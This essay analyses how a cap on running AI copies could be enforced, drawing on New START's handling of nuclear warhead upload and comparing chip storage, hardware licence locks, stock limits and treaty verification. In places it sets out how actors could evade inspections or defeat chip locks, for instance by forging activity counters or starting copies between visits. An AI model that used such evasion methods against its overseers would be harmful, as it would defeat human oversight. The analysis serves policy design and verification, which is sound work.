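From 2011 to 2026, the New START treaty capped how many long-range nuclear warheads the United States and Russia could each keep deployed, meaning on missiles or assigned to bombers. It did not cap warheads in storage. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed and another 1,930 in reserve in February 2026. "Upload" means returning stored warheads to missiles or bombers that a treaty had required to carry fewer.

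New START is the closest precedent for a cap on the number of AI copies, and it is some evidence against the argument that such caps can't be enforced. The United States and Russia could each have deployed hundreds of reserve warheads within months, but neither did so on a large scale while the treaty lasted.

### A cap with no limit on reserves

Earlier treaties had limited hardware. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on the warheads a country could deploy. A similar rule for AI would count all the copies an actor's servers could run, including copies that weren't running.

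The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, known as SORT, dropped this approach. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the treaty had no limits on missiles or bombers, no counting rules and no inspections, and the two countries may have counted different weapons. The limit was due to take full effect on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty would expire.

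SORT didn't require either country to destroy the warheads it took out of service. Bukharin's *A Breakdown of Breakout*, written soon after the signing, described American plans to keep 2,400 warheads in a "responsive force" and 3,000 more in an inactive stockpile. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, defended the reserve before the Senate. He said Russia had working factories that could make many new warheads a year, whereas the United States would need almost a decade to make one.

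Bukharin doubted that the factories gave Russia an advantage. He calculated that in 2015 Russia could build at most 2,000 warheads in a year, but would have missiles and bombers for only about 500 of them. Building more missiles would take time and warn the Americans. The United States, meanwhile, could take thousands of warheads out of storage and put most of them on missiles and bombers it already had.

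Russian officials made a similar objection when talks on a new treaty began late in George W. Bush's presidency. The Americans again proposed to limit only deployed warheads. The Russians replied that each side could then keep any number of launchers and any number of warheads in reserve, so it could expand its forces rapidly after leaving the treaty. They called this an unacceptable "break-out" potential.

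### New START's answer

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

A launcher here is a silo or a submarine's launch tube. Empty silos and the tubes of submarines under repair counted towards the 800. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping large numbers of empty launchers for a breakout.

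Under the treaty, each country could own any number of spare missiles, but had to label them and keep them away from the launchers, at declared sites where inspectors could check them. The treaty also banned systems for reloading launchers rapidly. Spare missiles were therefore treated much like Iran's stored centrifuges. The treaty didn't track warheads once a country had removed them from its launchers.

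To meet the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, the United States disabled 56 launch tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines. In September 2022 it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russian officials questioned whether the disabled tubes were really unable to fire missiles. An inspector would have the same doubt about an AI server that its owner had disabled by changing its software.

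Limits in the same proportions would allow the actor with 1,000 servers to run 10,000 copies on 100 active servers and to have 114 servers installed with power, including the active ones. The other 886 would go into monitored storage. A sudden breach could then add only 1,400 copies, compared with 90,000 under a count cap alone.

New START was looser than that, because it let each side deploy missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry. American submarine missiles carried four or five warheads each and could carry eight. An AI equivalent is an actor that spreads its permitted copies across its servers so that each server could run more.

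### How long upload would take

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, worked out how far each country could expand with the warheads, missiles and bombers it already had. The speeds vary greatly:

| Weapons | Time to upload | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Weeks or less | 300 to 780 | 200 to 586 |
| Submarine missiles | About six months for the US, months for Russia | 970 to 1,920 | 640 to 992 |
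| Land-based missiles | Several years | 400 to 800 | 878 to 1,254 |
| Total | Several years | 1,670 to 3,500 | 1,718 to 2,832 |

If the United States began all three uploads at once, it could have about 2,150 warheads deployed after a few weeks and 3,100 after six months, but the last 400 would take years to deploy.

Bombers are the quickest to load because many of their weapons are stored at the same bases. Crews could load those within days, and trucks could bring more from a central depot in New Mexico. A submarine has to return to port before workers can add warheads to its missiles, and the boats come in on a rotating schedule. Land-based missiles stand in 400 silos, and the Air Force has too few workers and facilities to refit them quickly. It also has 50 empty silos in working order, which would take several years to refill.

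The maximum is probably higher than the United States would want. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that a submarine whose missiles all carried eight warheads couldn't launch a smaller attack. A more realistic upload would add 400 to 500 warheads to the submarines and bring the American total to about 3,000.

Estimates for Russia are less certain. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts its reserve of long-range warheads at about 810, down from the 1,114 in Knox's figures, and its deployed warheads at 1,796. Uploading the whole reserve would increase the deployed force by 45 per cent. Knox reports that some analysts think Russia could add thousands more, because it publishes little and its factories may be able to process thousands of warheads a year.

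Even the maximum American force would be only a little more than double the present one, whereas the actor with 900 powered spare servers can multiply its running copies by ten within about an hour.

### Since the treaty expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered the previous September to keep to the three limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally answered it (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a better one. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

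American officials made no such promise. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament on February 6, 2026 that the limits were "no longer relevant", since China was rapidly expanding its arsenal and Russia had weapons the treaty didn't cover. He also said the president could order the American reserve into use. Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that there was an informal agreement to keep the limits, RFE/RL reported.

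Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen the disabled submarine tubes and allowed work to start from March 2026. Korda estimated in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (2023) that the 56 tubes could hold missiles carrying 448 warheads. He thought the navy was unlikely to reopen them, because new submarines would soon replace the old ones.

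In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the end of New START on American readiness to use this spare capability, according to the state outlet Sputnik International's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

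As of early December 2026, neither country is known to have begun a large upload, but a small one could go unnoticed for some time because the two countries no longer exchange data. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball urges the nuclear powers to prevent a large upload by pledging not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers.

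### Why the cap held

The slow pace of upload helped inspectors a great deal. A country would have needed about six months to fill its submarines with warheads, and inspectors visited several times in that period. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the host gave inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

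A large breach would have been hard to hide, even though inspectors checked only one missile at a time. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would be below 10 per cent. So the inspections could deter a large upload much better than a small one, which mattered less.

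The same spot checks on AI servers would detect an actor that ran extra copies all the time, but not one that started them between visits.

The limits on launchers also helped, partly because each side could verify them without the other's cooperation. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The launcher limits therefore remained easy to check after Russia stopped accepting inspections and sharing data, but the cap on active warheads became harder to verify. American officials were still highly confident that Russia had made no large move above the limits in 2024. They couldn't confirm that it had stayed under 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have slightly exceeded that number for part of the year.

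Bombers are the fastest weapons to upload, yet New START hardly restricted their load. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry 16 to 20, so the United States could have moved 480 more weapons to its bomber bases without breaking the treaty. The negotiators accepted this because bombers are a poor choice for a surprise attack, since they take hours to reach their targets and normally carry no nuclear weapons.

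Each country also had a reserve, so it could answer an upload with one of its own. The rough match between the reserves made the result of a race to upload uncertain. The United States had more stored warheads, but Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could sprint ahead if the Americans started such a race.

Most important, neither side had much to gain. A 2012 joint study by the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, which Korda quotes, found that Russia couldn't gain a significant military advantage by "any plausible expansion" of its long-range forces, even by cheating. Some American submarines are always at sea, where a first strike would be unlikely to find them, so they could retaliate however many extra warheads Russia had. In terms of the breakout formula, no reserve was large enough to reach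 the dangerous result, even if the warheads were uploaded quickly.

That wouldn't be true of a much lower cap. Bukharin considered a case where each country deployed only 500 warheads and the United States had given up its stored warheads and spare parts. Russia could then build 2,000 more in a year, although it would struggle to find missiles for them, while the United States could add only a few hundred. He proposed that the United States keep 2,000 plutonium pits, the explosive cores of warheads, in storage. These would offset Russia's production capacity but worry Russia less than finished warheads, because they would take longer to use.

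Critics of the treaty on the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that Russia couldn't be trusted and that agreements nobody can enforce add nothing to American security, according to FAS. But the cap ended without a sudden Russian buildup. The war in Ukraine ended the inspections, and by early 2026 American experts had largely agreed that the United States needed more warheads, chiefly because of China, according to *Life after New START* (2026). A cap on AI copies that bound only two companies or countries could fail the same way if a third were catching up.

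### Whether the ability to rearm deters cheating

New START left each side with more than a thousand deployed warheads. Several writers have asked what would happen if countries kept no ready weapons, only the means to make or assemble them. That scenario is closer to a strict cap on AI copies, under which most of an actor's power would be in its reserve.

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, proposed such a world in *The Abolition* (1984). He accepted that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and tried to make use of it. Factories would deter factories, he wrote, and blueprints would deter blueprints. The political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a related idea in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". In his version, the nuclear powers would take their warheads apart and store the pieces away from the missiles, under inspection. Their shared argument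 runs roughly as follows:

1. Every major power can rebuild or reassemble its weapons within a known time.
2. If one of them cheats, the others find out and do the same.
3. The cheat's monopoly therefore lasts only a short time.
4. An attack during that time wouldn't destroy the others' ability to rearm, provided they have spread out and protected their parts and factories.
5. The cheat would soon face armed enemies, so cheating isn't worth the risk.

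Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, thought this world would be more dangerous than the present one. In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), he expected a dozen or so countries to have plans for rebuilding their weapons at short notice, along with plans for striking one another's nuclear facilities. His reasoning also goes in steps:

1. In a serious crisis, each country knows that its rival could start rearming at any moment, or may already have begun.
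2. The first to have even a few weapons could use them to threaten the other, or to destroy its factories before they produced anything.
3. A country that waits may therefore lose its chance to rearm.
4. Even a government that wants peace has reason to start first, and knows that its rival has the same reason.
5. So any crisis could turn into a race to rearm, and the winner would be tempted to strike.

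Schelling preferred the existing arsenals because a country with submarines hidden at sea doesn't have to rush to act before its enemy does.

Both sides of this dispute accept that countries could rearm, but they disagree about whether the first to do so could make a short lead permanent. Schell and Mazarr's argument works only if the second country's reserve survives until it can be used, and Schelling doubts that it would. New START's record can't settle the question, because both parties kept the deployed weapons that made a lead useless.

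### Matching reserves of AI chips

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 servers and a cap of 10,000 copies. One breaks the cap by starting its 90,000 spare copies. The other notices a day later and starts its own. The first rival is then ahead by about 250 copy-years of work.

If work adds up, this lead soon stops mattering. Each rival now does about 274 copy-years of work a day, so after a year the cheat has done only 0.25 per cent more work than its rival. A company that cheated to write more software or serve more customers would gain almost nothing and lose the benefits of the agreement. Schell's reasoning works well in this case.

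A head start matters much more if early work compounds. Suppose that the copies work on improving the AI model itself, that 100,000 of them can double their own productivity every 30 days, and that progress under the cap is negligible. A head start of one day then keeps the cheat about 2 per cent ahead for as long as both sides keep doubling. A head start of four weeks, the time Heinonen allowed for detecting and answering an open breach in Iran, keeps it 91 per cent ahead. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the gap widens. The 30-day figure is invented, and AI research may well run into limits that slow both rivals, but compounding doesn't by itself shrink the percentage lead over time, whereas the lead would shrink if work only added up.

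A lead can also be decisive if the first to finish can stop the other. Suppose both rivals are racing to build a cyberweapon that needs 10,000 copy-years of work and could shut down the other's data centres. With a one-day head start, the cheat finishes about 22 hours earlier. That lead would be trivial for most products but might be long enough to use the weapon. This example is almost the same as Schelling's, with data centres in place of bomb factories.

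His problem is worse when breakout is faster. Loading reserve warheads onto missiles can take months, so a government that suspects it is happening can ask questions, send inspectors and wait for better evidence. If idle AI copies can start within an hour, a rival that sees an unexplained jump in power use may feel it has to start its own spare copies before investigating. The other side would then see a jump too, and a faulty meter could end the agreement even though neither side meant to cheat.

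Matching a violation can add to the harm. If the cap exists to protect wages, a rival that answers 90,000 illegal copies with 90,000 of its own doubles the damage. Nuclear upload has the same problem. FAS notes that each country would end up with hundreds more warheads aimed at it.

The conditions that favour each view are these:

| Condition | Favours Schell and Mazarr | Favours Schelling |
|---|---|---|
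| Time to start the reserve | Weeks or months, with visible preparations | Hours, with little to see |
| Value of a head start | Fades as the rival catches up | Compounds, or lets the leader disable the rival |
| The rival's reserve | About as large and as quick to start, and safe from attack | Smaller, slower or easy to destroy |
| Purpose of the cap | Keeping a balance between rivals | Avoiding a harm that one breach could cause |

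Idle chips in working data centres meet most of the conditions in the right-hand column if the copies would do AI research or build weapons. The data centres are also large, fixed and easy to find, unlike submarines. If one rival's spare servers were installed and the other's were in a warehouse, the first could run its extra copies for at least three months before the other could run any, enough for about 22,000 copy-years of work.

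Bukharin's proposal for plutonium pits suggests that both rivals would do better to keep their reserves in a form that takes longer to use. If both stored their 900 spare servers away from any power supply, neither could start them within a day in response to a false alarm, and inspectors would have weeks to notice the racks being reinstalled. Each would still be tempted to shorten its own delay by keeping cables, cooling and a grid connection ready. Schelling expected governments to prepare for rearmament in much the same way.

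## Choosing what to limit: running copies, idle chips, total chips or model weights

A regulator that wants to hold the actor in the example to 10,000 copies has to decide what happens to the 900 servers those copies don't need. The actor could keep using them, switch them off, fit them with locks, put them in storage or give them up. The regulator could also limit chip production or access to the model's weights. A project of 10,000 copy-years is a convenient test of these options because it takes 52 weeks at the cap and a little over five weeks with all 100,000 copies running.

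### A count cap alone

A cap on running copies restricts the actor the least. The actor keeps all 1,000 servers and may use the spare 900 for anything the cap doesn't cover. The breakout time is five weeks for the test project and an hour or less for copies that do harm merely by existing.

Few people propose a cap on running copies for today's AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, and none of the thresholds they list limits the number of copies. The closest are two limits on processing speed. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Anthony Aguirre would prohibit more than 10²⁰. Each proposal would require a licence at a hundredth of its limit.

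An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 8,000 of them reach almost 8 × 10¹⁸. The actor would need a licence under either proposal but could keep every chip. Hardware at Miotti's ceiling could run about 126,000 copies like those in the example, so these ceilings are far too high to enforce a cap of 10,000.

### Switching spare chips off

The actor could keep the 900 servers in its data centre as long as they stay off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose this as a fallback in a draft treaty for MIRI. Wherever inspectors can't be sure what AI chips are doing, the owner would have to power them down, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off.

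The check is simple because a chip without electricity can't run anything. Inspectors could meter each circuit and seal each switch without needing to understand the actor's software. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the only measure that stays reliable when all other monitoring leaves doubt.

Switching the servers off hardly changes the breakout time, since the actor could restart them within a day and still finish in about five weeks. It mainly shortens the detection time, because any power they drew would be a breach.

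Removing the power and network cables would add a little delay. If reconnecting one server took a technician two hours, 30 technicians working eight-hour days would need seven and a half days to reconnect all 900. This would delay the project by only three or four days, because the servers would come back gradually. Meanwhile, the actor would lose the lawful work of 7,200 chips and still have to pay for the building that houses them.

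### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip with a built-in lock would run only while it held a valid licence from an outside authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of computation, after which it would shut down or slow severely until the authority renewed the licence. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the licence is a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that if a chip needs a licence for any use, the authority can shut it down remotely by refusing to renew the licence.

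Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design for future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential circuit. A licence would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
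3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up part of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of an H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

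This design suits spare chips well. Each licence works only for one random number from one block, so the actor couldn't transfer a licence from a permitted server to a spare one. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip couldn't keep its allowance while switched off in storage. A chip that stayed on but idle could keep it, however, because the allowance is used up by operations, not time. The authority should therefore give spare chips no allowance.

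If the authority licensed 100 servers and refused the other 900, the breakout time would depend on how long the actor took to defeat the locks or steal the signing keys. If the actor did neither, the project would take 52 weeks, even though the stock would still be 1,000 servers.

Licences do less if the 900 servers have them for other work, such as training. The lock controls whether a chip can compute, and a chip licensed for training could run copies instead. Once others detected the breach, the authority could refuse to renew, and the extra copies would stop when their allowance ran out:

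| Allowance left when renewals stop | Work the 90,000 extra copies could still do |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 250 copy-years |
| 7 days | 1,700 copy-years |
| 30 days | 7,400 copy-years |

The work done before detection adds to this. Shorter licences limit a breach more tightly, but they also make a network failure more likely to stop lawful work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communications or even deliver licences by hand.

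### Storing or destroying the surplus

Moving the 900 servers to a monitored warehouse lengthens the breakout considerably, although the actor still owns them. If installing them takes three to six months, the project would take 17 to 29 weeks. Inspectors would only need to count the servers, seal the doors and watch for lorries. MIRI's draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and lets inspectors observe the transfer.

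Destroying chips goes further, because the actor would have to buy or rent replacements. The draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify that the owner has destroyed them, and it forbids selling their parts without permission. Its precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each navy had to scrap.

Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, replacing 7,200 chips would cost about $225 million, which a large company or a government could afford. The wait for delivery and installation would be a greater obstacle than the cost.

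Storing chips may cost their owner nearly as much as destroying them. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so one stored for three years would be far behind the newest chips. Storage makes more sense for a short agreement or one that either side expects to collapse.

Scher and colleagues considered whether to propose destroying the world's AI chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to build the chips and factories required to break out. They decided against it because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI and thought inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

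### Limiting the number of chips

With a stock limit, the arithmetic no longer depends on what the actor decides to do:

Most copies the actor can run = servers × copies per server

With 120 servers, the actor can run at most 120 × 100 = 12,000 copies. A breach would add 2,000 copies to the permitted 10,000, and the test project would still take about 43 weeks. Others might need four weeks to detect and answer an open breach. In that time, the extra copies would do about 150 copy-years of work, compared with 6,900 under a count cap alone.

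A looser limit leaves the actor more room for lawful work but shortens the breakout:

| Servers allowed | Most copies | Time for 10,000 copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 52 weeks |
| 120 | 12,000 | 43 weeks |
| 200 | 20,000 | 26 weeks |
| 500 | 50,000 | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 weeks |

A regulator can also start from the breakout time it wants:

Servers allowed = work the project needs ÷ (copies per server × breakout time in years)

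For a breakout time of six months, this gives 10,000 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 200 servers.

A stock limit set to fit the cap cannot make a project take longer than the permitted copies would need to finish it on their own. The 10,000 permitted copies could finish 1,000 copy-years of work in a little over five weeks and 100 copy-years in under four days. If a dangerous project were that small, the regulator would need a lower cap or a way to check what the copies were working on.

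The limit also has to cover rented chips, or the actor could own 120 servers and rent 880. And it holds down the number of copies only until better software lets each server run more.

The actor would lose 880 servers, but it could sell them to hospitals, universities or other companies, which could start using them the same month. A limit on one actor therefore harms society less than switching the same chips off, unless everyone is under the same limit, because then there would be no buyers.

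Limits on chip production work much more slowly. The draft treaty would let its governing council cap yearly output so that nobody could accumulate enough chips for a rapid breakout. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, only this one and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* include production caps. The caps should be practical to enforce because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

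A production cap would leave the actor with its existing 1,000 servers, so the breakout time would stay at five weeks. But it could prevent the actor from doubling its stock, which would cut that time to less than three weeks. If the actor couldn't replace old servers and a fifth of the original stock wore out each year, it would have 200 left after four years and a breakout time of six months. The draft treaty would allow replacements and some growth, so the stock wouldn't shrink this way. A production cap would also make chips scarcer for everyone, including users a copy cap wouldn't affect.

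### Restricting access to the weights

An actor without a model's weights can't run copies of it, however many chips it owns. Keeping the weights secret can therefore stop thieves and rival companies from running copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring every running copy by using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely.

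This does little against an actor that is already running permitted copies. The actor in the example has the weights on 100 servers and could copy them to the other 900 in about a minute, so its breakout time would still be five weeks.

A stricter version would keep the weights encrypted and let only approved servers unlock them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists licences for running a particular model among its further options. Like a chip licence, this would depend on hardware that its owner couldn't break into. The actor could also load a different model on the spare servers. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and the draft treaty has no provisions to stop people from using those models.

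### What the MIRI agreement would restrict

The draft treaty is the most detailed plan for controlling AI hardware. It is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto on its council. The treaty restricts training and research but allows inference on existing models, so using it to enforce a cap on copies would extend the proposal.

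The treaty's central limits apply to training. It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research that made training more efficient, because such research would let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips.

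To enforce these limits, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned if inspectors had continuous access. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Countries would also keep a register of chips and update it every 90 days.

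The treaty text sets an ambitious deadline of 120 days for countries to find and consolidate all the chips it covers. An appendix gives a longer estimate, about two years, for the smallest groups of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Monitoring would begin with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and reach those above 1,000 by the tenth. If the actor's 8,000 chips were H100s in one data centre, inspectors would be there within ten days.

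They would then find nothing wrong with 100,000 running copies, as long as the model existed before the treaty. Some of the treaty's tools would be useless for a copy cap. Slow network cables between chips, for example, would prevent large-scale training but still allow inference, which is what the cap restricts. A limit on memory bandwidth, which the treaty also permits, would work better because running copies depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory.

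The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would also need to change. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and at the example's rate they could run 200 copies. Training a large model across many small sites is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. Copies working on separate tasks don't have that problem, so 50 such sites could run 10,000 copies. The treaty forbids splitting up chips to avoid monitoring, but a copy cap would also have to limit how many small sites one actor could own.

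Scher and colleagues allowed inference partly because the models available in August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that controls would also have to cover inference if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running or could substantially automate AI research. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 suggests that running existing models deserves more attention now than it did when they wrote.

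The treaty could enforce a copy cap if it added a limit on copies for each actor, a count of how many copies each server can run, and a rule that surplus servers go into storage or stay off. Most of the inspectors, registers and transfer rules could remain as they are.

The draft would also require a country that leaves to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its monitored chips. Because a government might ignore these requirements, Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working without approval from several countries and switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres.

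### How ready chip-level controls are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that take measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Features inside the chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but countries might have to replace hardware that wasn't secure enough. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around all three technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

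Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chips. They think engineers could design and install some of these in as little as several months of concentrated work, since older factories could make them and rivals could inspect them. New features inside the chips would take several years to become common. They would also be hard to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Overall, Harack and colleagues judged that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

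*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that most of the verification methods it describes need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip and check its work. Engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years. Until such methods are ready, countries could often compensate by allowing more physical inspections.

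By 2026 the technology was not ready for these plans. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even chips such as the H100 have no trustworthy record of how their owners use them. A server's owner can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. Nvidia's "confidential computing" feature, which is meant to protect data while a chip processes it, doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have broken it at low cost.

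Monfared and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't require trusting the chip. A checker sends the chip a mathematical puzzle and times the answer. A chip busy with other work takes longer, and a related test can show whether its memory is already in use. Inspectors might use these tests to check that a spare chip is idle. For now, the results are only statistical clues, and some of the puzzles use a lot of power.

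Locks for existing chips are at a similar stage. Petrie's earlier proposal would add a licence check through the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. He considers this the fastest route. But a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install the update. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that researchers had proposed ways to control chips at known sites but hadn't finished developing them.

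A regulator introducing a copy cap in December 2026 could therefore use meters, seals, cameras and warehouses immediately, but it would need new chips before it could use licences robust enough to stop a determined government.

### Objections and replies

Limits on hardware affect medicine, science and business as well as dangerous projects. MIRI's draft treaty therefore exempts medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that officials judge safe. Exemptions are harder to grant under a copy cap, because an exempt server can also run forbidden copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends developing chips that can do only certain kinds of AI work. A hospital could own such chips without adding to anyone's spare capacity, but they would have to be built first. Governments could compensate chip owners sooner. Scher and colleagues suggest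 that governments buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites.

An attacker who stole the signing keys for the locks could unlock every chip that relied on them, while one who destroyed all the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes separate keys for different batches, encrypted backups in widely separated places, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to issue a licence. He designed the locks mainly to stop a secret $1 billion project by a group outside government. A state that helped design or manufacture the chips would be much harder to stop, so storing a government's own spare chips in a warehouse is safer than relying on the locks.

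Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre issue short codes computed from its data. Rivals could learn nothing from the codes alone, but could use them later to check that nobody had altered the data. They would then run their tests on the real data inside a neutral data centre that they had jointly built and secured, and only the results would come out. No such data centre exists yet. An advantage of storage and stock limits is that inspectors learn much less from counting servers in a warehouse than from checking what working servers compute, although a rival could still learn from the count how much computing power a military has.

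Harack and colleagues warn that if outsiders can turn off a country's chips, a rival might do so to gain an advantage in a war or in trade. But if a few countries could veto shutdowns, the power might rarely be usable in an emergency. Any one country can block a shutdown if it needs everyone's consent, whereas a system in which chips need a fresh licence from everyone to keep running lets any one country cause a shutdown by withholding approval. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects against abuse but makes a quick response less likely.

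### Quantity or readiness

The argument against count caps concludes that enforceable limits must target the stock of hardware. Licences and storage show that this is too strong, because both can lengthen breakout time without removing a single chip from the stock. For a response that has to work by a certain date, the relevant number is:

Copies available by the deadline = copies per server × servers that can be working by then

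Suppose the deadline is four weeks after the actor decides to cheat. If its 900 spare servers are on or switched off, all 1,000 can be working by then, enough for 100,000 copies. If the spare servers are in storage and need three months to install, only 100 can be working, enough for 10,000 copies. An actor under a stock limit of 120 installed servers could run 12,000. By this test, storage is slightly stricter than the stock limit, although the actor with stored servers owns more than eight times as many.

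The quantity of hardware matters more in a long project. A project needing 100,000 copy-years of work would take ten years with only the permitted copies. An actor with 900 servers in storage could install them in three months and finish in about 15 months. With 120 servers and no way to get more, it would need more than eight years. Storage gives other countries at least three months to act before the extra copies start running. If they detect the breach but can't agree on a response, the actor will soon be using all its servers.

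Readiness is also easier to restore quietly, since an actor that kept a site prepared could reinstall its servers in weeks, so a rule about storage should cover the site as well as the servers. At 10 kilowatts each, 120 servers need about 1.2 megawatts plus cooling. An actor with a grid connection of that size and no large generators couldn't run 1,000 servers at full load, even if it reinstalled them overnight.

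A limit therefore has to control how many chips an owner can have running before others can respond. Reducing the total number of chips does this, and it still offers protection if others never respond. Storing chips is enough if governments can be relied on to act within a few months, and it lets the owner get them back if the agreement ends.

For the actor in the example, monitored storage and a small grid connection look like the best choice available now. Licences could later allow some of the surplus to return to lawful work, once new chips have locks that withstand serious attacks. The table gives the breakout time for the project of 10,000 copy-years:

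| Option | Breakout time | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cap alone | 5 weeks | Counting the copies | The actor can start 90,000 more within an hour |
| Spare chips verified as off | 5 weeks, with faster detection | Lawful work of 7,200 chips | The actor can restart them within a day |
| Renewable licences, refused to spare chips | 52 weeks if the locks hold, 5 weeks if they fail at once | New chips, a licensing authority and the work of the locked chips | Nobody has proved the locks against a determined state |
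| Monitored storage | 17 to 29 weeks | Lawful work of 7,200 chips, which lose value in storage | Advance preparation can cut installation to weeks |
| Destruction of surplus chips | 52 weeks, unless the actor rents or quickly buys more | About $225 million at 2025 prices | The loss is permanent even if the agreement fails |
| Stock limit of 120 servers | 43 weeks | The actor gives up 880 servers, though others may use them | Rented or hidden chips, and better software |
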